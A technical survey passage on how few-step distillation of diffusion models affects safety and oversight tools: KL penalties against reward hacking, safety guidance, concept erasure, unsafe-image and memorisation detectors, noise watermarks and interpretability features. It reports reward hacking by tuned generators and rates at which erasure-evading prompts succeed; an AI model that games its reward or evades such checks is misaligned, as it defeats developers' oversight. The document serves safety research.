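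This solves only part of the problem. The last jump adds no noise, so the sum leaves it out. An eight-step model has seven penalised steps, a two-step model has one, and a one-step model has none. The sum bounds the drift of the state that enters the last jump, but not how the tuned network then transforms that state.

The penalty is also awkwardly weighted toward late steps, when little noise remains. In a schedule where α² + σ² = 1, it penalizes the same change to the predicted image about 420 times as heavily at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 0.9. Jena and colleagues argue that a penalty meant to preserve variety should instead be heavier in the early, noisy steps, because they found that those steps determine which kind of image appears, while late steps fill in detail.

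Still, the penalty helped in practice. Shekhar and Zhang tuned an eight-step consistency model on 4,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward. Its CLIPScore, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.254 to 0.247 without a penalty and rose to 0.263 with the KL penalty. ImageReward, another score they did not train on, rose from 0.023 to 0.298 without the penalty and to 0.651 with it. The unpenalised model scored higher on one metric, an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt. Three other measures of divergence gave broadly similar results to KL.

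As they lowered β to weaken the penalty, human preference for the images peaked at β = 0.0001 and then declined, while the reward model's score kept rising. A developer watching only that score would have missed the decline.

The coefficient β that works for a teacher may not suit its student. Jena and colleagues found that a coefficient of 10 worked well for Stable Diffusion XL but broke the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. Each setting they tried took 32 hours on an H100 GPU.

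### Comparing distributions instead of paths

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TDM-R1*, tune a four-step student that follows a deterministic path. They add noise to the student's images and to its teacher's, which gives both distributions smooth densities, and penalise the difference between the two noised distributions.

Training requires only the gradient of this KL, not its value. The gradient depends on the difference between two scores, which are the slopes of the two log-densities. The teacher provides one score, and a second diffusion network, which is continually trained on the student's latest images, provides the other.

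The distribution-level penalty is a looser constraint than the per-step penalty. If tuning made two pieces of noise swap images, the per-step penalty would count both as departures, while the distribution-level penalty would be zero because the collection of images is the same. Luo and colleagues consider the per-step penalty unnecessarily strict. However, their version provides a direction for training without giving an overseer a number for how far the model has drifted.

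Any KL in this direction also penalizes lost variety only lightly. If a student stopped making half of its teacher's images but kept the other half in the right proportions, its KL would be ln 2, about 0.69.

Luo and colleagues train another diffusion model as a surrogate reward so that they can use rewards such as object counts, which provide no gradient. The surrogate learns to give images that score above their batch's average a higher probability, relative to a reference, than images that score below it. The log of that relative probability is a reward with a gradient that can be used to train the student. Because the student's path is deterministic, each intermediate state leads to exactly one image and can be given that image's score.

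The table shows the results of training on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The other columns are quality scores not used in training.

| Model | Evaluations | GenEval | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80 | 0.63 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| The same, tuned with Flow-GRPO | 80 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
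| Four-step student | 4 | 0.61 | 5.41 | 4.05 | 0.99 |
| Student tuned with TDM-R1 | 4 | 0.92 | 5.42 | 4.07 | 1.11 |

The student gained almost as much on GenEval as the full model did, and its quality scores held up. When Luo and colleagues tried the simpler approach of adding a standard reinforcement learning loss for diffusion models to the student's distillation loss, the images turned blurry and later got worse. Such losses amount to weighted denoising errors, so they train the network to predict blurry averages, which a few steps can't sharpen.

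Another option is to tune the teacher first and then distil it. This keeps the ordinary per-step penalty available during tuning, although distillation can then add its own drift. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a student made this way improved quickly but levelled off early, apparently because its teacher limited it.

### Continuing to distil during tuning

*Flash-DMD* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the failures of earlier few-step methods. Hyper-SD, which used ImageReward, produced overexposed images that looked like oil paintings. PSO, which used PickScore, produced over-smoothed images with little detail. The paper attributes both problems to scoring only clean images, which meant the training signal reached only the last, low-noise steps. Those steps control colour and texture but not composition, so the models learned the reward's superficial preferences.

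To fix this, at the high-noise steps they use a reward model that can score noisy states. They also keep the distillation loss running throughout, alternating updates that raise the reward with updates that pull the student back towards its teacher.

The HPSv2 score, which was not the reward here, fell further when there were more reward updates per distillation update. It was 0.296 before tuning and ended at 0.2945 with one reward update per distillation update, 0.2904 with five, and 0.2874 with ten. Reward tuning alone gave 0.2882. The distillation loss seems to restrain the student, though these differences are small and the score fell in every case.

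The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Chen and colleagues say that tuning only the high-noise steps beat tuning all of them, but it scored higher on ImageReward (0.981 against 0.942) and lower on HPSv2 (0.290 against 0.293). Neither run tuned only the low-noise steps, where they say the problem lies.

In their comparison of four tuned models, Hyper-SD's oil-painted images unsurprisingly had the highest ImageReward, but they also had the highest HPSv2. Both scores come from networks that imitate human preferences, and these networks can give high scores to the same features. A good result on a score that the developer did not train on is therefore only limited evidence against reward hacking, which is a weakness in this whole line of research.

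A tuning method can also drop the distillation loss entirely. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) describes one such method, Reward-Instruct, as sensitive to how much the reward function can express. The quality of the reward matters more when there is no distillation loss to keep the model close to its reference.

### Penalising the starting noise

In a one-step generator, only the starting noise has a density that is always easy to compute. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, freeze the distilled generator and train a small network f to improve the starting noise by changing it from x₀ to x₀ + f(x₀).

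If f adds the same shift c to every piece of noise, the per-step formula with σ = 1 gives a KL of |c|²/2. Eyring and colleagues show that something similar holds for a general f, as long as it changes slowly:

KL(changed noise ‖ original noise) ≈ average of ½|f(x₀)|²

The same frozen generator then processes both kinds of noise. Passing two distributions through the same function can't make them easier to tell apart, so the KL between the image distributions is at most the KL between the noise distributions. This upper bound is usable even for a one-step generator, and computing it doesn't require a path or a Jacobian.

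The larger the image, the more slowly f has to change to keep the approximation accurate. Let L be the most that f can change per unit of change in the noise, and let d be the number of values in the noise. Eyring and colleagues prove that the approximation is off by at most d(−ln(1 − L) − L). With 12,288 values, this bound is 0.6 for L = 0.01 and 66 for L = 0.1.

The guarantee fails at L = 1 because f(x₀) = −x₀ is then allowed, which turns all noise into zero and makes the generator produce the same image every time. The true KL is infinite in this case, but the approximation gives only ½ per value. Over 12,288 values that adds up to 6,144, so a penalty with non-negligible weight would discourage a total collapse. The penalty would be much smaller for a collapse in only a few directions.

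Eyring and colleagues tested the method on three distilled generators, including SD-Turbo and FLUX-Schnell. They report that it recovers a substantial part of the improvement from searching for good noise separately for each image, which can take more than ten minutes per image. The method's main restriction is that the generator is frozen, so tuning can't make it produce images it couldn't already produce. This limits both how much the generator can gain from tuning and how far it can move from the reference.

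Other safeguards use only the finished images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a vision-language model compare each output with an image that the frozen base model made from the same prompt, and lower the reward if it detects a known kind of drift, such as a shift towards photorealism. This would work with any number of steps, but only for faults that the developer has listed. Wang and colleagues take the reward from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It keeps learning during tuning, so an exploit that works at first may soon stop working. Their four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 beat the 40-step original on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts. However, the discriminator keeps the model close to real images rather than to its reference.

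### Does distillation cause reward hacking?

Several researchers report that few-step models are especially prone to reward hacking. Chen and colleagues call reinforcement learning on distilled models notoriously unstable, and Eyring and colleagues link the problem to the missing KL term. *ReDiF* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning for distillation, names reward hacking as its main limitation. Its reward kept rising after image quality had stopped improving, and this happened earlier in larger models.

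But reward hacking also happens in undistilled models. Deng and colleagues used DDPO, with no KL penalty, to tune a 50-step Stable Diffusion model on 45 animal names. The reward was an aesthetic score that doesn't depend on the prompt. The tuned model made similar images whichever animal the prompt named. Their own method, which includes a KL penalty, improved the score and kept the animals recognisable, but it also differs from DDPO in other ways.

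Theory gives a reason to expect this. Jena and colleagues prove that if a model can represent any distribution and training maximises only the average reward, the best solution for each prompt is to produce the single highest-scoring image every time. The proof does not depend on the number of steps. Real training usually stops well before the model reaches that point, but it still moves the model towards it.

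He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, test the penalty more cleanly, on an undistilled model. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps and measured image quality with HPSv3, a newer preference model that was not used in training. The second and third rows below differ only in the KL penalty.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
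| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO, without its diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The full penalty prevented the damage but gave up much of the reward. GARDO tries to avoid this trade-off by penalising only images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that scores below the image on the training reward, then subtracts the average of the same share on two other reward models. A large difference means the training reward ranks the image much higher than the other two models do. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of images with the largest differences.

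He and colleagues' results suggest that this reduces reward hacking, but don't support their conclusion that it is enough to prevent it. With the selective penalty but no diversity bonus, HPSv3 still fell from 9.70 to 8.61, though that is far better than 6.91. GARDO also resets its reference to the current model whenever the KL passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps, so the penalty limits how fast the model moves but not how far it ends up from where it started. A small KL at the end of training therefore wouldn't show that the model is still close to the original.

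GARDO's penalty is the per-step KL, so a deterministic one-step student can't use it directly. The selection rule needs only finished images and extra reward models, and a developer could in principle combine it with a penalty on the noise. Training on several rewards at once is less reliable. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that this delays and lessens reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, and *ReDiF* reports similar results for its few-step students.

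The most direct way to test whether distillation makes things worse is to tune a teacher and its distilled student on the same reward. Shekhar and Zhang come closest to this. They compared a 20-step diffusion model tuned with DDPO against its eight-step consistency version tuned with RLCM. Both methods use the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and neither was their own. These are the scores before and after training on HPSv2:

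| Score | 20-step model | 8-step student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | 21.590 → 21.179 | 21.181 → 21.393 |
| Aesthetic | 6.246 → 6.011 | 6.005 → 6.067 |
| CLIPScore | 0.266 → 0.263 | 0.254 → 0.265 |
| BLIPScore | 0.477 → 0.484 | 0.456 → 0.482 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 → 0.504 | 0.023 → 0.505 |

The student improved on all five scores, and the 20-step model got worse on three. Shekhar and Zhang repeated the experiment with three other rewards. Across all four rewards, the student finished above its starting point in all 20 comparisons, while the 20-step model finished below its own in 12. They write that the student's gains on the score it trained on also came at the expense of other scores, but these averages don't show it.

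This is evidence against the idea that distillation by itself makes a model hack its reward, but it isn't a controlled test. The student started lower on every score, so some of its improvement may just be recovery of what distillation had lost. Shekhar and Zhang also chose the training settings for each model separately and don't report scores on the training reward. If the 20-step model gained more on that reward, it may have lost more on other scores just because it was optimized more strongly. In Luo and colleagues' GenEval results, the full model likewise lost some image quality while the student lost none, but the two models were also tuned with different algorithms. Isolating the effect of distillation would require tuning both models with the same algorithm and penalty, then comparing their images once both had gained the same amount of reward.

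## Checks that use the intermediate steps of image generation

A KL penalty restrains a model while a developer tunes it. Other safeguards act each time the model generates an image, and many of them read or alter the states between noise and the finished image. A generator with one to four steps has few or no such states. Some of these safeguards depend more on comparing two predictions than on having many steps, but step distillation often damages that comparison too.

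### Steering with two predictions

Most text-to-image models follow their prompts through classifier-free guidance. During training, the developer sometimes deletes the caption, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without one. At each step of a run, the sampler passes the same noisy state z through the network twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and combines the two velocities:

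guided v = v(z, ∅) + ω · (v(z, c) − v(z, ∅))

The difference in brackets is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image, and the guidance scale ω amplifies it. If one value of the velocity is 2 without the prompt and 3 with it, a scale of 3.5 gives 2 + 3.5 × (3 − 2) = 5.5. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt with a description of something unwanted, so the amplified difference pushes the image away from what it describes.

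Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, turned this arithmetic into a safety feature. Their sampler makes a third prediction from a fixed list S of unwanted content, such as violence and nudity, and subtracts a correction γ. In terms of the predicted noise ε, with s as the guidance scale:

guided ε = ε(z, ∅) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − γ)

γ = μ · (ε(z, S) − ε(z, ∅))

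The sampler sets μ separately for each value in the image. μ is zero wherever the prompted prediction exceeds the unwanted one by more than a threshold, which limits the changes to harmless pictures. The three milder settings start correcting only after 15, 10 or 7 of about 50 steps, so that the composition can form first. A momentum term strengthens corrections that keep the same direction from step to step.

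The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Classifiers flagged 39% of the images generated without safety guidance and 18% of those generated with an ordinary negative prompt. With safety guidance, they flagged 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%, from the weakest setting to the strongest. One classifier's false alarms account for roughly the last 9%, so the strongest setting may have removed nearly all the inappropriate content. FID, for which lower is better, rose from 14.4 to 18.8, but people in a user study slightly preferred the images made with safety guidance.

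A four-step generator would finish before a seven-step warm-up ended, so safety guidance could act only at its strongest setting, which has no warm-up. Even then, momentum would have almost no time to build. This is a deduction from the settings, and no measurements of safety guidance on a few-step model have been found.

### What happens to the second prediction

*On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022) removed the second pass that guidance needs by training a single student model to match the combined output of both passes. This is called guidance distillation. Lai and colleagues explain that the student takes the guidance strength, ω, as an extra input, and that a second stage of training then reduces the number of steps. The first stage can be used without the second. For example, FLUX Dev, an open image model, has distilled guidance but still takes 50 steps by default.

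SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, two few-step models, have no adjustable ω. Their developers fixed the guidance in the weights at a scale they have not published. For a given prompt, such a student approximates

student v(z, c) ≈ teacher v(z, ∅) + ω · (teacher v(z, c) − teacher v(z, ∅))

Nobody can split this sum back into its two parts. A user can still run the student with an empty prompt, but distillation did not train that output directly. Distillation still changed that output, because the student uses the same weights to produce it and the prompted output.

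Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, measured this on 1,000 noised photographs. They took the difference between a model's predictions for "nudity" and for an empty prompt, then compared its direction in each few-step model with its direction in a related full-step model. They used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. SD3.5 Turbo scored 0.30 and FLUX Schnell 0.07. The differences were also longer in the few-step models, by up to 3.9 times for Turbo and about 5 times for Schnell. Schnell's score needs some caution because it was compared with FLUX Dev, and its developer has not disclosed which model it was distilled from. FLUX SCFM, which Ziv and Sharif lightly distilled from FLUX Dev themselves, scored 0.64.

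They name the fixed guidance as a main cause. Their evidence supports this for the change in length. Raising FLUX Dev's scale from 1 to 3.5 made its difference 3.6 times as long, almost exactly what the formula predicts. But the same change raised its cosine similarity with Schnell only from 0.055 to 0.068, so fixed guidance explains very little of the change in direction.

*VSF* (2025) reports that applying the guidance formula to a few-step model makes the pictures unusable. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) explains that guidance relies on the two predictions having nearly the same structure. Early in a 50-step run, both predictions are blurry averages, so their difference changes the image only slightly. A few-step model predicts two quite different pictures, and subtracting one from the other leaves remnants of both.

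Their repair, NAG, moves the subtraction inside the network, to the attention layers that carry information from the prompt into each part of the image. These layers produce features Z⁺ for the wanted prompt and Z⁻ for the unwanted one, and NAG computes

Z = Z⁺ + φ · (Z⁺ − Z⁻)

where φ sets the strength. It then caps the size of Z relative to Z⁺ and blends the two, which keeps the features close to values that later layers can handle. NAG needs no retraining.

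On four-step FLUX Schnell, NAG raised the CLIP score from 31.4 to 32.0 and lowered FID from 25.5 to 24.5. On NitroSD-Realism, a one-step model, it raised the CLIP score from 31.8 to 32.4 and lowered FID from 26.2 to 24.0. The negative prompt in these tests was "Low resolution, blurry", so the scores are evidence of better pictures but not of safer ones. In sample images, NAG did remove glasses and a tiger on request. How reliably it suppresses nudity or violence is an open question.

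A developer can also train a few-step model so that it keeps guidance. *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2024) distils at a guidance scale of 1, where the empty-prompt prediction cancels out of the guidance formula, and then applies guidance at any scale when sampling.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure uses the same difference between predictions, but during fine-tuning. The common ESD method trains the model's prediction for an unwanted concept towards

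v(z, ∅) − η · (v(z, c) − v(z, ∅))

which points away from the concept, with η setting how far. Here there are measurements on few-step models. Ziv and Sharif generated images from 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and counted how many NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged:

| Erasure method | SD3.5 Large, 28 steps | SD3.5 Turbo, 4 steps | FLUX Dev, 50 steps | FLUX SCFM, 4 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
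| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| DICE | not applied | 3.2% | not applied | 5.3% |

Both students are less safe than their teachers before erasure, which explains part of the gap afterwards. ESD removed nearly the same share of flagged images from FLUX Dev (78%) and its student (74%), but it removed 53% from the more heavily distilled SD3.5 Turbo, against 66% from its teacher. Unlike these students, FLUX Schnell started out slightly safer than FLUX Dev, with 23.5% of its images flagged before erasure.

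DICE is Ziv and Sharif's method for few-step models. ESD normally collects noisy states from the model's own runs. In a few-step model, most of these states are very noisy, and the concept direction is most distorted at high noise levels. DICE instead has the student make a finished image and then adds noise to it at every level, which produces intermediate states that the student would not pass through in normal use. DICE also penalises any change from the student's original predictions and discourages the network from attending to the unwanted word.

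How well DICE works depends on the detector. A second detector, SD-Checker, flagged 66% of SD3.5 Turbo's images before erasure and 43% after. Prompts designed to get around erasure produced flagged images 12% of the time on Turbo and 32% on Schnell.

### Stopping an unsafe image before it is finished

Prompt filters miss many prompts that lead to inappropriate images. Only 1.5% of the I2P prompts counted as toxic text, but the set as a whole produced inappropriate images 39% of the time. A filter on finished images checks the picture itself, but only after the system has done all the computation to generate it. In-generation detection checks the image partway through and stops the run if the image looks unsafe.

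Detectors use different signals from the generation process. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) uses the predicted noise, while *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses features from inside the network at an early step. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a probe on the clean image that the model predicts at each step and uses the probe's score as feedback during training.

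*FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on nine generators, mainly at step 20 of 50. A linear formula turns the compressed state into a rough 128 × 128 picture, a filter removes fine grain, and a classifier judges the result. The classifier trains first on nearly clean pictures and then on noisier ones. Its accuracy was 86–91% on the five generators it had trained on and 74–89% on the other four. On two of those four, SDXL and SD3.5, it missed about a third of the unsafe images. An ordinary filter for finished images flagged all these rough pictures, safe or unsafe.

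All of these runs used 50 steps, and no accuracy figures were found for runs of one to four steps. A four-step run has only three intermediate states, at widely spaced noise levels, and a detector would probably need retraining on those states.

Losing this check matters less than losing guidance, because its main purpose is to save computation. FlowGuard runs after 20 steps, in which a four-step student could make five finished images. An ordinary filter can then check a clean image instead of a noisy one. A developer who wants to stop early could check the clean image that the student predicts after its first step, but this would save at most three evaluations.

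Filters on the prompt or the finished image don't need the intermediate steps, so they can run with any generator, but anyone who runs an open model can switch them off. Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that generated images that Stable Diffusion's own safety checker would have withheld.

### Recognising memorised training images

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, which can expose private or copyrighted material. Normally, different starting noise gives different images for the same prompt. With a memorised prompt, almost any noise leads to the same picture, so the text must be pushing the image unusually hard. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measure that push at each step and average it over the run:

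d = average of ‖ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)‖

This is the length of the difference that guidance multiplies by ω. An ordinary guided run already computes both predictions, so the check adds almost no computation.

They tested it on 500 prompts that Stable Diffusion v1 had memorised and 2,000 that they assumed it had not, with 50 steps per image. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen memorised prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. They also report the share of memorised prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

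| What the detector reads | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step, one image | 0.960 | 76.0% |
| First step, four images | 0.990 | 91.2% |
| First ten steps, one image | 0.989 | 94.4% |
| Similarity between 16 finished images | 0.934 | 52.3% |

The method in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) also detects memorisation early in the run, with an AUC of 0.991 on Stable Diffusion v2.0.

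This check needs only one step, so a low step count does not rule it out, but distilled guidance might. In Ziv and Sharif's test, the few-step models had much longer differences than their full-step relatives even on ordinary photographs, and the gap was widest at high noise, where the first step happens. A threshold set on the teacher could therefore flag harmless prompts. A new threshold would fix this if distillation multiplied every difference by the same factor, because the ranking of the prompts would stay the same. The change in direction suggests that the distortion is less uniform. The check would also need an extra pass with an empty prompt, which doubles the computation for a one-step generator. I found no test of this detector on a distilled model.

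Distillation may reduce the need for the check. In *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, Jiang and Zou (2026) trained teacher models that memorised their data, then distilled those models. When the training set was 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, 21.7% of the teacher's outputs closely matched a training image, compared with 2.8% of the one-step student's. The reduction was smaller for text-to-image generation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 200 repeated image–prompt pairs plus other data, then distilled it into a four-step student. In one setting, the average similarity of outputs to training images fell from 0.361 to 0.338, and the highest similarity fell from 0.605 to 0.577. These experiments cover only consistency distillation, and the four-step student's closest matches to training images were still nearly as close as the teacher's.

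Comparing several finished images is still possible with any generator, and few-step models make it faster. Generating sixteen four-step images takes 64 evaluations, fewer than the 100 needed for one guided 50-step image. However, few-step students may produce less varied images in general, which would make similarity between images a weaker sign of memorisation.

### Watermarks in the starting noise

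A developer can mark images as AI-generated by hiding a pattern in the noise from which each image is generated. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) puts the pattern in the frequencies of the noise, and *Gaussian Shading* (2024) encodes a message in the signs of the noise values. A program reads either mark by inversion, which means running the sampler backwards from the finished image to estimate its starting noise. Inversion works fairly well even without the original prompt.

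A forward step of length h takes the state x to x′ = x + h · v(x). Reversing it exactly requires v(x), but x is unknown. The standard method uses v(x′) instead, assuming that neighbouring states are nearly the same. This assumption holds over 50 small steps, but *ReNoise* (2024) points out that it is inaccurate for few-step models.

The one-number generator that multiplies its noise by 0.01 shows how large the error can be. Written as a single step of length 1, its velocity is −0.99x, so starting noise of 1.5 gives an "image" of 0.015. The backward step uses the velocity at 0.015 instead of at 1.5, and estimates the noise as 0.015 + 0.99 × 0.015, or about 0.03, which is fifty times too small. Gaussian Shading uses only the sign, which is still correct here, but the signs are not guaranteed to be correct for an image with thousands of interacting values.

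*ReNoise* improves the estimate by feeding it back into the network and repeating the backward step. In the example, this converges to 1.5 but takes almost 70 rounds to get halfway. For a single jump of length 1, convergence is only certain if changing the input always changes the velocity by a smaller amount. *ReNoise* found that its method converged in practice. But Ziv and Sharif found that SD3.5 Turbo's velocity is 1.8 times as sensitive to small changes in its input as its teacher's, and FLUX Schnell's is 4.8 times as sensitive as FLUX Dev's. This higher sensitivity could make convergence harder. *TurboEdit* (2024) instead trains a separate network to find the noise for SDXL-Turbo, using eight evaluations in total. Both methods are for editing images, and a reconstruction good enough for editing may not recover a watermark.

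In the names of two newer watermark readers, "one-step" describes how the watermark is read, not how the image is generated. *OSI* (2026), short for one-step inversion, trains a network to predict the sign of each noise value in one pass. *FARI* (2026) trains an add-on to the generator so that it can invert an image in one step. *FARI* trained on images from a 20-step sampler and tested on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1, so its results don't show that a watermark survives in a one-step generator.

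The approach could still suit few-step models, because a network trained on a student's own images does not have to retrace the student's steps. It would fail where several starting noises lead to the same image. If the student closely follows its teacher's path, a developer could also try running the teacher backwards. This wouldn't work for students that turn the same noise into a different image than the teacher does. Recovering the starting noise is also harder for consistency models that add fresh noise between jumps, because the finished image then depends on that later noise as well as the marked starting noise. *Gaussian Shading* lists its reliance on deterministic samplers as a limitation.

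Inversion can cause problems even with many steps. Umrajkar and Singh (2025), in *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks*, compared FLUX Dev with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that poor inversion weakened the recovery of Tree-Ring marks. No accuracy figures were found for Tree-Ring or Gaussian Shading on a generator with one to four steps, though some may exist.

Other watermarks don't use the starting noise. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) trains the generator to add a mark. The mark could still be read with high accuracy when the original model did most of the denoising and the watermarked version did only the last few steps. A few-step generator might therefore be able to add such a mark, although further fine-tuning can stop the model from adding it.

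### Hallucinations in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models also generate by denoising. They start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in some of the tokens at each step. The record of these steps, called a decoding trace, shows how uncertain the model was about each token and when. TraceDet is a detector trained to use this trace to find hallucinations, meaning unsupported or false statements, in the answer. According to *DynHD* (2026), TraceDet learns to select the most informative steps.

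*TRE* (Weng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula instead of a trained detector. It adds up the entropies of the tokens filled in at each step t, where entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for a token are. It then multiplies each step's sum by t/T, where T is the number of steps, and adds up the results. Later steps count more because the gap between true and false answers was widest there.

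They tested both detectors on two models, LLaDA and Dream, with 128 and 64 steps. Averaging their AUC figures (here as percentages) over three question-answering datasets gives:

| Detector and model | 128 steps | 64 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TraceDet, LLaDA | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| TraceDet, Dream | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| TRE, LLaDA | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| TRE, Dream | 80.7 | 81.4 |

Halving the trace did no clear harm, but 64 steps is still a long trace, and some detectors need a minimum number of steps. *HIVE* (2026), for example, uses the last eight passes of a run with 32 or 64, which is more passes than a four-step model makes.

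TRE can be calculated for any number of steps, even one. It also depends less on timing than its design suggests. On LLaDA, giving all steps equal weight lowered its AUC from 82.2 to 81.1 on one dataset and from 85.6 to 85.1 on another, and did not lower it on the third. Most of the signal seems to come from the model's uncertainty about each token when it fills that token in.

That uncertainty may change in a few-step model. The model has to fill in more tokens at once, without conditioning each on the others, which could raise the entropy of correct answers too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation*, train students to follow the teacher's trace in fewer steps, and add an objective that favours the teacher's most likely outputs. That objective could instead lower entropy and make a student more confident in its wrong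 answers. I found no tests of TraceDet or TRE on such a student.

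## Interpretability tools on distilled and quantized models

Step distillation removes most of the states between noise and image, but each remaining pass still produces activations. Tools that read activations can therefore still run on a few-step generator, and in image models they carry over surprisingly well. Quantization keeps every step but changes the activations, and how well the tools work afterward depends mostly on how many bits are left.

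### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each layer, a network holds a list of numbers for every patch of an image or every token of a text, often more than a thousand numbers long. A single number can respond to several unrelated things, which makes the raw list hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

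activation ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Each f is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each s gives the strength of that feature in the current activation. Almost all the strengths are zero. Researchers try to work out what a feature represents, such as a tiger-like texture, by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of the one property it detects, a sparse autoencoder trains without labels and produces thousands of candidate features.

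### Features learned from a single step

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, which is distilled from the open image model SDXL and generates images in one to four steps. They ran Turbo for one step on 1.5 million captions and recorded what each of four internal blocks added to the network's running state. Each pass covers a 16 × 16 grid of positions, so each autoencoder had 384 million activation vectors to train on. The best ones used a dictionary of 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time.

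Adding a feature's direction at chosen positions changes the picture there. To measure this, Surkov and colleagues took pairs of prompts such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with a bunny. They moved the strongest features from one prompt's run into the other's, then checked how well the new image matched the first prompt and how much of the second prompt's image it kept. In eight of nine kinds of edit, moving features worked better than moving individual neurons or raw activations, although raw activations also did well. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes moved it elsewhere in the picture instead.

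They then applied the same autoencoders, without further training, to Turbo's four-step process and to the original SDXL's 20-step process. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoders can reproduce, stayed high throughout both. The active features changed little between consecutive steps for most of the run.

Surkov and colleagues had to adjust their method to change the original SDXL's images, because guidance amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Suppose a feature shifts a prediction by δ and the guidance scale is ω. Adding the feature in both passes leaves the difference unchanged, so the guided prediction moves by only δ. Adding it only in the pass with the prompt moves the guided prediction by ωδ, and also subtracting it in the other pass increases this to (2ω − 1)δ. At a scale of 5, these shifts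 are δ, 5δ and 9δ. This calculation treats the network's response as linear, which is only roughly true, but it fits their results. A tiger texture stayed invisible when they added it in both passes, even at double strength, and adding it in the prompted pass while subtracting it in the other worked best.

The evidence for transfer has gaps. High explained variance means that the dictionary still describes the activations well, but a feature could respond to somewhat different content in the other model, and the only evidence on this is example images. The same limitation applies to FLUX, where features from one-step FLUX Schnell also altered images from FLUX Dev at 25 steps. None of these experiments tried to detect unsafe content. They also moved tools from the student to the teacher, while an overseer will more often have tools built for the teacher.

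### Moving controls from the teacher to its students

*Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) tested that direction with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. Some, called concept sliders, turn an attribute such as age up or down, and others teach the model a style. Gandikota and Bau trained each adapter on the original SDXL and plugged it unchanged into four students, each made by a different distillation method. The table shows each adapter's effect as the percentage change in the image's CLIP score.

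| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 26.8 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 29.8 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 | 28.9 |

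On average, adapters moved from the original model to its distilled students kept 87% to 103% of their effect. The smile slider was more than twice as strong in Turbo as in Lightning, although Gandikota and Bau describe the differences between students as minor. A developer who relied on an adapter to limit what a model generates would need to reset its strength for each student. Adapters trained on students also worked on the original model, but LCM's design made it hard to train adapters on that student.

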